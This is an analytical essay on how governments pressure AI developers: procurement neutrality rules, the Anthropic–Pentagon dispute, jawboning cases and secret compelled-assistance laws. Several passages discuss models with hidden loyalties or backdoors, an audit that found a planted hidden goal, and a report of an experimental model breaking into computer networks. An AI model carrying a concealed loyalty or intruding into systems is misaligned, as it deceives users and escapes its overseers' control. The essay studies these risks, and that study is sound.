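In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget office director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Every new request for a language model after December 11, 2025 must include contract terms on the two principles. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a document summarizing the model's training, risks or test scores.

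An agency that wants more assurance, such as for a public chatbot, can also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, and the results of bias tests. It can ask where any training outside the United States took place and what the vendor changed to comply with another government's regulations. A company selling a product built on Qwen might then have to explain what Alibaba had done to satisfy Article 4, if it knew. But agencies don't have to ask about foreign compliance, and the question covers only regulations, so a vendor might not mention a favor that a foreign official had requested informally. The agency also doesn't have to publish the answers.

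Under the guidance, agencies should make these requirements a condition of payment, so that they can cancel the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The executive order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. The General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, is due to provide sample contract terms. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable.

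Critics also object that the terms are so vague that vendors may benefit from guessing what officials want. Neither document defines an ideological dogma. The order's only example is DEI, and Vought's restatement of the principle omits it. A vendor can't easily tell whether a blunt answer about climate change would count as truth-seeking or as ideology, and it can lose the contract if an official disagrees with its judgment. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, expect companies to bias their models without being asked if they think it will win them approval or a contract.

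Chinese companies have a similar incentive to guess, but a Chinese chatbot that offends the regulator can lose its right to operate, whereas an American vendor loses a customer. The American vendor can also choose disclosure over guessing under the neutrality principle, though not under the truth-seeking one. Some of the vagueness is deliberate, because the order directs the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to leave vendors room for different approaches. A detailed list of approved answers would remove the guesswork but would be much closer to censorship.

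### The uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had set conditions on the use of its models, and the Pentagon wanted them removed. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

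In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on weapons that kill without human control and on surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, with threats that went well beyond the contract, and Anthropic refused.

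On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The government had never applied that label to an American technology company. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3, under two laws.

The government's case rested mainly on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, though Anthropic told the Pentagon before the designation that it had no objection to that use. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly change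 a model to reflect the company's own moral judgments before delivering it, which would in effect give the model a secret loyalty to its developer.

The district court found little evidence for this. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government without relying on sabotage, arguing that a military that depends on a vendor's model can't plan properly if the vendor keeps control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable worry, but the Pentagon could address it by buying from someone else, which the court agreed it was free to do.

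### Two lawsuits and two results

Anthropic's free-speech claim, as the district court describes it, was that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements and discriminated against its viewpoint. This differs from a compelled-speech argument, which would hold that forcing a company to change what its model says forces the company itself to speak. Compelled speech would have been harder to argue, since Anthropic could refuse the contract and did. The two restrictions were also purely contractual, so dropping them wouldn't have changed Claude's output. The argument would fit better if the government ordered a company to retrain its model.

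Anthropic sued in two courts because each designation had its own route for review.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
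| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld, 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. In his memo, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the designation came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly criticized the government's position. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

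In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), however, the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's support of AI regulation. The judges also relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic may be unable to alter a deployed model, but it can change the next version, and the Pentagon can't use the old one forever.

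The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that manipulation requires subversive and deceptive acts, which don't include "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

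This disagreement matters more than the result for distinguishing open policies from hidden loyalties. On the majority's reading, a restriction can be manipulation whether the vendor announced it or concealed it, so disclosure gives the vendor little protection. Henderson would require deception for a restriction to count as manipulation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

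The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

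### China's guidelines for government offices

In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state planning agency issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which encourage government offices to use models for answering citizens' questions, drafting documents and predicting disasters. For general tasks such as the first two, offices should use only models that have completed the regulator's filing process. These models have therefore gone through the security assessment required for public chatbots.

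The guidelines also require departments to decide which questions a model should answer and which it should refuse, and to deal promptly with "sensitive content". When departments approve training data, they should draw on the news media's experience in content review. Because the Communist Party supervises the Chinese news media, this gives the Party another way to influence the models. County governments should normally use the models of the government above them, so a province's choices can determine the answers in every county office.

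Offices must also display prominent risk warnings and label AI output, which Vought's guidance doesn't require. Both governments have published their buying rules, but neither requires an office to publish its model's restrictions.

In China, the purchasing rules mostly repeat what the law already requires of every public chatbot. Purchasing rules matter more in the United States, because constitutional protection of free speech makes it difficult for the government to require political neutrality of all chatbots. The government has much more freedom to require neutrality in the products it buys.

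### Do the conditions reach the public model?

The federal conditions apply only to what agencies buy, but other users may notice them, depending on how the company complies. Instructions in one agency's system prompt affect only that agency, while fine-tuning affects everyone who uses the same model. Many officials use the models that companies sell to the public. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the General Services Administration signed agreements in August 2025 for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, and congressional offices largely use ordinary commercial products. A company worried about a federal bias test can build a second model, which is expensive, or adjust the one it has.

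Claude Gov shows that a company can give governments a different version of its model without changing the version other customers use. A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention probably shows this too. The agency was using the commercial Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model suitable for their work, and nothing in the court's account suggests that the company loosened the restrictions for everyone.

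In both cases, though, the government needed fewer safety restrictions than the public has, and a company has good reason to lift those restrictions for only that customer. Political neutrality requirements seem much more likely to spread to public models, because a company that has removed what officials call bias from its government model would struggle to explain why it left that bias in the public one. Researchers could check for this by putting matched political questions to public models released before and after December 2025. A shift in the answers wouldn't prove that the guidance had caused it, since companies also compete for conservative customers.

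### Terms in classified contracts

Vought's guidance exempts national security systems, only encouraging agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. An intelligence agency can therefore buy a model without asking for any of the disclosures. Neither the order nor the guidance prevents the agency from specifying in a classified contract how the model should treat particular subjects.

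The public doesn't know whether any such terms exist. The Anthropic dispute doesn't show whether they do, because Hegseth put his "any lawful use" instruction in a published memo, and much of what is known about the negotiations emerged only because Anthropic sued. A company that quietly accepted a condition on its model's answers would leave no court record. Secret standards are already likely elsewhere in American AI policy. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that classified benchmarks will determine which models should go through a new voluntary review before release. She also describes the export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June.

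Some secrecy is easy to defend. If a contract specifies how a model ranks military threats, an enemy could use the text to avoid detection. The agency isn't being deceived, since it knows what it ordered, but the people who work with the model may know less. Suppose a contract requires a model to leave an allied government's abuses out of intelligence summaries. The official who wrote the term knows about the omission, but an analyst who reads the summaries might not, nor might a congressional committee that relies on the analyst. The model would then have a secret loyalty under the definition by Kwon and colleagues, even though its operator had asked for the omission.

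### Who looks for loyalty to the buyer?

The Foundation for American Innovation, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, argues that the government has a conflict of interest in checking models for hidden loyalties. The executive branch has strong reason to catch a model that secretly favors its developer or a foreign state, and its agencies have the expertise to look, but it has no such reason to look for a model that favors the executive itself. It also awards the contracts, licenses chip exports and brings antitrust cases, so companies want to please it. The access that lets officials check a model also gives them a chance to influence it.

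The federal documents fit this argument fairly well. In his memo, Michael worried about biases that Anthropic might have hidden. Vought's list includes a question about changes made to comply with any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". A vendor that had tuned its model to please the White House could answer that question truthfully without mentioning the tuning, though its system prompt or bias tests might still reveal it.

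The neutrality principle forbids partisan coding in anyone's favor, including the president's, but the agency heads who enforce it mostly owe their jobs to the president. The executive does have some reason to look for hidden loyalties, since a new administration would be keen to find a loyalty to the old one. But that check might come years too late, and it wouldn't work for a hidden loyalty to the presidency itself, a form of singular loyalty that the next president might be happy to inherit.

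The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Companies might welcome it, because they could tell an official who wanted a hidden bias that the evaluator would find it. But a congressional majority from the president's party might prefer not to know. The evaluator would also need access to a model's parameters and training data. In an experiment the foundation cites, auditors with that access found a goal that researchers had planted in a model, while a team that could only question the model failed. This result also gives some support to the Pentagon's fear that its own tests might miss a bias in Claude, though they might also miss one in any other vendor's model.

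Outsiders can already run simple tests on the public models. The Oversight Board, for example, asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro for flyers against Trump and found no sign that either model was protecting him. Claude Gov would be harder for outsiders to test, because Anthropic makes it for government users.

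## Informal pressure on developers

Anthropic could sue over the Pentagon's demands because officials had put them in memos and a formal designation. An official who phones a company, or who complains about its chatbot in public and mentions the law, may leave the company nothing to challenge in court. Such pressure is called jawboning when the official threatens the company or hints that it could lose a benefit. Other informal influence is open. The Global Network Initiative cites the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, and the British government's agreement with developers to test their models before launch.

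Jawboning can leave the government's role hidden even when the company publishes the resulting rule. Suppose a minister's aide calls the maker of an assistant to complain about how it describes the minister, and mentions a pending license. A week later the company adds a line to its published guidelines saying that the assistant won't characterize serving politicians. Anyone can read the new rule and see the assistant follow it, but nobody outside the call knows that the minister's office asked for it. Readers will attribute the rule to the company's own caution and have no reason to ask whose interests it serves. Under China's system, by contrast, the state's general demand is public and the company's implementation is mostly hidden.

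### When persuasion becomes coercion

American courts have distinguished persuasion from coercion since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission "to encourage morality in youth", which had no power to ban anything. It sent a book distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices listing publications it considered objectionable for people under 18, including the novel *Peyton Place*. In the notices, the commission typically asked for the firm's cooperation, or thanked it in advance, and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecution. The commission also mentioned that the police had the list, and an officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders and collected unsold copies from shops, although the state later conceded that several of the listed books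 weren't legally obscene.

The Court held that this system of informal censorship was unconstitutional, rejecting the state's argument that the commission was only giving advice. Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but the Court found that his compliance wasn't voluntary, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. In one notice, the commission told him to use its list as a guide to similar publications that weren't named, so he had to guess what else it disliked.

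In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its gun advocacy. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had alleged enough for its case to continue. The test is whether a reasonable person could take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts consider the official's wording and authority, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Vullo was still "free to criticize" the NRA, according to the opinion, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

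These cases protect chatbot makers only if courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, which isn't settled. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-speech group FIRE, cites lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI in which judges have to consider the question. FIRE warns that if they decide the answers aren't speech, officials could order the outputs they want and would no longer need informal pressure.

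### Who can sue

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts, including posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court threw the case out, 6–3, without deciding whether any official had coerced a platform. People who want a court to stop such pressure must show that officials caused the restrictions on them and are likely to cause more. Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* reports that the majority found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had regularly used their own judgment.

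Chatbot users would find that link even harder to show than people whose posts were removed, who at least know which post disappeared and when. A user who gets a vague answer about a politician doesn't know that the model gave a sharper one last month, and the model might have worded the two differently even without government pressure.

In *Bantam Books*, the Court let the publishers sue partly because it thought a distributor who lost a few titles would have too little at stake to go to court. An AI company under pressure to soften one answer is in much the same position as the distributor, since it loses almost nothing by making the change and could lose a lot by fighting the government. But a chatbot's answer has no separate publisher who could sue in the company's place.

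The Trump administration settled the *Murthy* case in March 2026. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, stresses that the settlement contains no finding that the Biden administration censored anyone. The settlement bars three federal agencies from threatening five social networks over the plaintiffs' own posts, so it doesn't protect chatbot users. The agencies may still tell a platform that something is false or harmful, as long as they don't attach a threat.

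### Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, wrote on X that the answer violated India's rules for internet platforms and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini wasn't always reliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar answered that being unreliable didn't exempt a platform from the law.

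On March 1, a few weeks before a general election, Chandrasekhar's ministry sent platforms an advisory. The ministry told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to users in India, to label such models as fallible, and to make sure the models didn't threaten the integrity of the election. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done, and the ministry reminded them that breaking the underlying rules could lead to prosecution. After an outcry from the industry, Chandrasekhar said that startups were exempt. On March 15, the ministry issued a revised advisory that dropped the demand for permission but kept the labeling requirement.

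On March 12, Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India, "out of an abundance of caution". But Google had already said in December 2023, two months before the question about Modi, that it would limit its chatbot's answers about elections in the coming year. The restriction may therefore have been Google's own plan, a response to the minister, or an existing plan that Google made stricter because of his complaint. The announcement doesn't show which, but outsiders can at least ask, because Chandrasekhar complained in public.

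### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An advocacy group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had ranked Donald Trump last. He argued that this contradicted objective fact because Trump had moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and has Jewish family members.

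The Missouri Attorney General's press release about the letters, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, gives a different list of the chatbots that ranked Trump last: ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. If only three did so, one of the lists is wrong, and Bailey may have threatened Microsoft over an answer that Copilot never gave.

In his letter, Bailey asked Microsoft whether it had ever had a policy of treating people differently because of their politics, and whether it had reason to think its algorithms did so in practice. He also demanded all documents on how the company suppressed or demoted "any particular input" to produce a curated answer, and all records that explained Trump's ranking. He didn't ask Microsoft to change the ranking, though he clearly disapproved of it.

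Bailey backed the demands with Missouri's consumer-protection law, which covers false advertising, and suggested that Microsoft might lose a federal "safe harbor" for neutral publishers. He seems to have meant Section 230, which protects internet companies from some liability for what other people post. The magazine Reason objects that he distorted the law. The statute doesn't require neutrality, and it isn't clear that it covers a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot writes them itself. Bailey nevertheless called what he wanted "voluntary compliance", much as Rhode Island's commission had asked for cooperation.

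Two legal scholars quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* thought the companies would win in court. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said an attorney general may enforce consumer law but can't use the threat of an investigation to change how a product ranks the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford said officials often send such letters for reasons other than winning a lawsuit. They can use embarrassing internal emails to shame a company, which may find it easier to appease them than to insist on its rights.

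Part of Bailey's case is reasonable. A company that advertised a neutral chatbot after secretly training it to disparage a politician would be deceiving its customers, and anyone looking for hidden loyalties would want his first question answered. But he asked it while insisting that a ranking of presidents, which is largely a matter of opinion, had a correct result that favored the president his own party supports. Missouri had also been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, where it argued that this kind of pressure was unconstitutional.

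According to FIRE, no lawsuit followed. FIRE says the threat "no doubt" put pressure on OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers, but cites no answer that changed. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or didn't reply. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the rankings before and after the letters. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because Trump signed the order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing two weeks after the letters, and a company that moved him up the list could have been responding to Missouri, to the federal government or to neither.

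Congress is better placed to uncover such pressure because it can subpoena private messages, which no outside test of a model would reveal. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to learn whether the Biden administration had pushed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products. Jordan, a Republican, asked only about a Democratic administration.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

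In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its model GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organizations, while officials looked into security concerns. OpenAI limited the release at first. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) summarizes the press reports. The request concerned who could use the model, and nothing in the reports suggests that officials asked OpenAI to change the model's answers.

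The reports don't mention a threat either, but OpenAI had just seen the government restrict access to a competitor's models. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut the models off worldwide. The controls stayed in place until June 30. Because of this episode, HSF Kramer doubts that the government's new review of models before release is as voluntary as the executive order behind it states.

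A test based only on threatening words would miss this sort of pressure, although *Vullo* requires courts to consider the context. An official who can delay a valuable product could also use that leverage to influence its content, for example by mentioning in the same meeting that its answers about the president seem unfair. The company would likely understand that export controls were a possible consequence without being told. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6.

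The legal basis for the government's role in model releases is unclear. In August, the American nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) requested records that would show what authority and criteria agencies use to decide which companies may release their products and which customers get access to the most advanced models.

On August 3, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026), including Missouri, wrote to OpenAI about an experimental model that had broken into several computer networks. Like Bailey's, the letter came from officials who can investigate the company. But it concerned a security failure, and threatening a company over a security failure isn't an attempt to suppress speech. Counting official letters would therefore be a poor way to measure political pressure on what models say.

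### What governments answered when asked

The Oversight Board had found that models are more likely to refuse to criticize repressive governments, but its tests couldn't show whether any government had asked for this. To find out, the Board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, according to Board member Asare-Kyei (2026) in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*. The Board chose countries whose governments often ask social media companies to remove posts or hand over user data, and whose information laws work reasonably well.

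The Board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to

- obtain users' prompts, or aggregate data about them
- obtain the models' responses
- have models produce or not produce specific information
- have models promote or avoid particular opinions, perspectives or factual claims.

It also asked for the legal basis of any such contact and for data and examples. None of the agencies supplied the information.

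| Reply | Agencies |
|---|---|
| No such information, or no relevant policy | All six in Brazil; Germany's Federal Network Agency; India's ministries of electronics and IT, home affairs, and information and broadcasting; the UK's Home Office and Ofcom |
| Too expensive to answer, then no reply to a narrower request | The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| No policy; would neither confirm nor deny holding the rest | London's Metropolitan Police |
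| Exempt because of commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property; refused again on appeal | India's Election Commission |
| No formal reply | South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |

Asare-Kyei describes all the requests as declined, which seems slightly unfair to the twelve agencies in the first row. They answered that they had no such information, and that may be true. A telecoms regulator in Bonn, for example, has no obvious reason to influence a chatbot's output. However, the replies don't distinguish between having no records and having no policy, and an agency without a policy can still phone a developer without leaving a record.

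The reply from India's electronics ministry is odd because the ministry sent out the March 2024 advisory. It may have read the Board's request as covering only approaches to individual companies, or only a more recent period. Either way, its reply shows that such a denial rules out little, since the contact was already public.

The Election Commission cited trade secrets in its refusal. An agency would normally do so only for documents that it has, so the commission may hold correspondence with AI companies, though that correspondence could be about buying software. The Metropolitan Police cited national security and criminal investigations, which would apply at least as well to requests for a suspect's chat logs as to requests to change a model's answers. These refusals don't prove that the agencies pressured developers, and neither does the silence of the three companies that Platformer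 contacted, which might have been following their lawyers' advice.

### What the companies count

Companies could disclose informal government pressure themselves, but their transparency reports mostly cover requests for user data. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests they receive for users' prompts and the models' responses, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. These figures matter for privacy, but they don't show how often a government asked for a model to answer differently, which government it was, what it wanted or what the company did.

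OpenAI also publishes its policy on government requests to remove or restrict content. The policy describes how the company evaluates a request, including its effect on human rights. OpenAI may inform users unless the law prohibits it, but the policy doesn't require it to. Because the policy concerns removing or restricting content, it might not cover a request to present a government more favorably, or a complaint that includes no request, such as a minister's remark over dinner.

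Plenty of contact between officials and developers is harmless. Officials are entitled to criticize chatbots, and sometimes they should. If an assistant gives the wrong dose for a children's medicine or the wrong date for an election, the health ministry or election office should tell the company, which should fix the error. Even a complaint about a political answer can be right. Gemini's answer about Modi might have been careless, and a company that checks such an answer and improves it has not necessarily given in to pressure.

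Publishing these contacts would do honest officials little harm, since a health ministry has no reason to hide that it corrected a dose. It would also let readers judge doubtful cases by checking whether the official identified an error or just disliked the answer, and whether the complaint came with a threat. FIRE's draft SMART Act would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. That would help where a company is too nervous to publish the contact itself. The act wouldn't cover state officials like Bailey unless states passed similar laws, and it wouldn't cover ministers abroad.

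## Secret orders: compelled assistance under a gag

Some laws let a government order a company to help it and forbid the company to reveal the order. The newspaper assistant whose maker had to obey an intelligence agency and keep quiet was imaginary, and whether a real one could lawfully exist depends on what these laws let governments demand. Legislators wrote the laws mainly with phone and email companies in mind.

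### Orders for records and messages

A national security letter is a written demand the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* lets the FBI demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, as well as "electronic communication transactional records", roughly data about messages but not their text. A senior FBI official must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI might use such a letter to learn who owns a chatbot account, but the statute does not authorize it to demand the conversations or a change to a product.

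The gag applies only if an official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The company may then tell only its lawyer, the people it needs in order to comply, and anyone else the FBI approves, and the gag binds them too. The FBI must report all these requests to four congressional committees twice a year.

A company that objects to the gag can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to keep it in place. The gag stays in force while the court decides. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*, the judge must uphold the gag if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the harms listed in the statute. That standard is easy to meet, and the judge can rely on classified evidence that the company never sees.

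The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2009) describes a recipient's lawsuit that led to a new procedure, under which the government has to justify the gag and the court isn't bound by the government's own certification of the risk. The district court then held a closed hearing without the plaintiff and still upheld the gag. The plaintiff, internet provider Nicholas Merrill, had received his letter in 2004 and couldn't publicly identify himself until 2010.

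Foreign-intelligence directives go further because they reach the content of messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies target foreigners abroad with the help of American communications companies. A secret court approved the program's procedures for up to a year at a time but did not rule on each target. The section lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they expire. A company can challenge a directive before the secret court, but the court can also order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it disobeys. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection may continue until March 17, 2027.

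A directive can require any assistance necessary for the collection, which may include engineering work. But the law also calls for as little interference as possible with the target's service, and an order to change what a chatbot tells the target would be hard to reconcile with that.

### Orders that can change a product

British law explicitly allows a minister to give a company a technical capability notice, under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants it may receive later, but doesn't itself require it to hand over anyone's data. Regulations specify what a notice may require, and the act allows this to include removing encryption that the company has applied. A notice can therefore force a company to redesign a product, and can require work outside the United Kingdom.

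A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance decisions, must approve the notice. The minister must also consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the likely number of users. Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* bars the company and anyone working for it from disclosing the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission. The notice expires after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements, but the section gives no end date for the gag. Unlike the American statute, it also lists no exception for lawyers.

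Under Australia's assistance law, passed in December 2018, agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to do something it can already do, or use a technical capability notice to make it build something new. The law covers almost any electronic service with users in Australia, and the help it lists includes installing software and modifying a service. An employee who reveals a notice without authorization risks up to five years in prison.

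The Australian government can't use these powers to make a company build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another form of electronic protection. The law defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, and exempts those introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. So the ban protects the general public more than the target. Companies object that a tool for opening one phone can usually open others of the same kind.

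Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep the secrets they learn in doing so. The article doesn't list the kinds of help required, provide for court review or give companies a way to object. Western governments often cite it as a reason to distrust Chinese technology. Chinese officials reply that no law requires companies to install backdoors. The wording is broad enough to cover a change to a product, but that doesn't show anyone has used it to require one.

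| Power | Data or product changes | Approval | Gag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security letter | Certain records only | Senior FBI official | If the FBI certifies a risk |
| US Section 702 directive | Communications, with the technical help needed to collect them | Secret court approves the program | Yes |
| UK technical capability notice | Product changes, including removal of encryption | Minister and judicial commissioner | Yes |
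| Australian technical capability notice | Product changes, but no systemic weakness in electronic protection | Attorney-general and communications minister | Yes |
| Article 7 in China | Unspecified | None in the article | Duty to keep intelligence secrets |

### Yahoo's scanner and the San Bernardino phone

The closest precedent for a secret change to a mass-market product comes from Yahoo. In October 2016 Reuters reported that the company had built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials had specified. The New York Times then reported that a secret court had ordered the search, and that Yahoo had adapted a system it already used to detect spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading and said that no such scanning existed on its systems, but didn't say whether any had existed in 2015.

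According to Reuters, Yahoo's executives hadn't told the company's security team about the program. The team found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Alex Stamos, the head of security, left soon afterwards, but the order stayed hidden from users for more than a year. The software copied some of their mail but didn't change any of the messages they received.

In Apple's dispute with the FBI, the demand was public from the start. After the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI obtained a court order under the All Writs Act, a general 1789 law on court orders, requiring Apple to write a special operating system so that investigators could guess the passcode of the attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing among other things that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI bought a tool from someone else and dropped the case. As Lee, Loring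 and Ryan of the law firm Jones Walker point out in *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, no court settled whether the act can force a company to alter the security of its product.

### Apple's encrypted backups

The British government made a similar demand in secret. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if it is served with a warrant. On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that the government had served Apple with a capability notice the previous month, requiring access to encrypted material from users anywhere in the world.

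Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK later that month. The Record noted that Apple could not lawfully have named a notice as the reason, but Apple did say that it had never built a backdoor and never would. British users could see that they had lost a feature, and the press told them why. If Apple had kept offering the setting but secretly weakened it, they would have had no reason to ask about it.

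The government tried to keep even the court case secret. It asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, not to announce that a hearing was taking place. The judges refused, calling this "a truly extraordinary step" in their published ruling, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025). They also refused to hide the parties' names. Five members of the US Congress had asked for permission to discuss the alleged notice with Congress, but the judges had no power to grant this and referred them to the minister.

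In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had withdrawn the notice and issued another aimed at British users, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a timeline by the campaign group Privacy International, which has brought its own case. The tribunal dismissed Apple's challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple then had to start again, and *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported its return to the tribunal in August 2026.

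On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Its judges found that confirming this would tell adversaries nothing they couldn't learn elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). According to the community news site anoni.net, they also inferred that the government had authorized some of the briefings behind the press stories (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal won't consider whether the notice is lawful until the first half of 2027.

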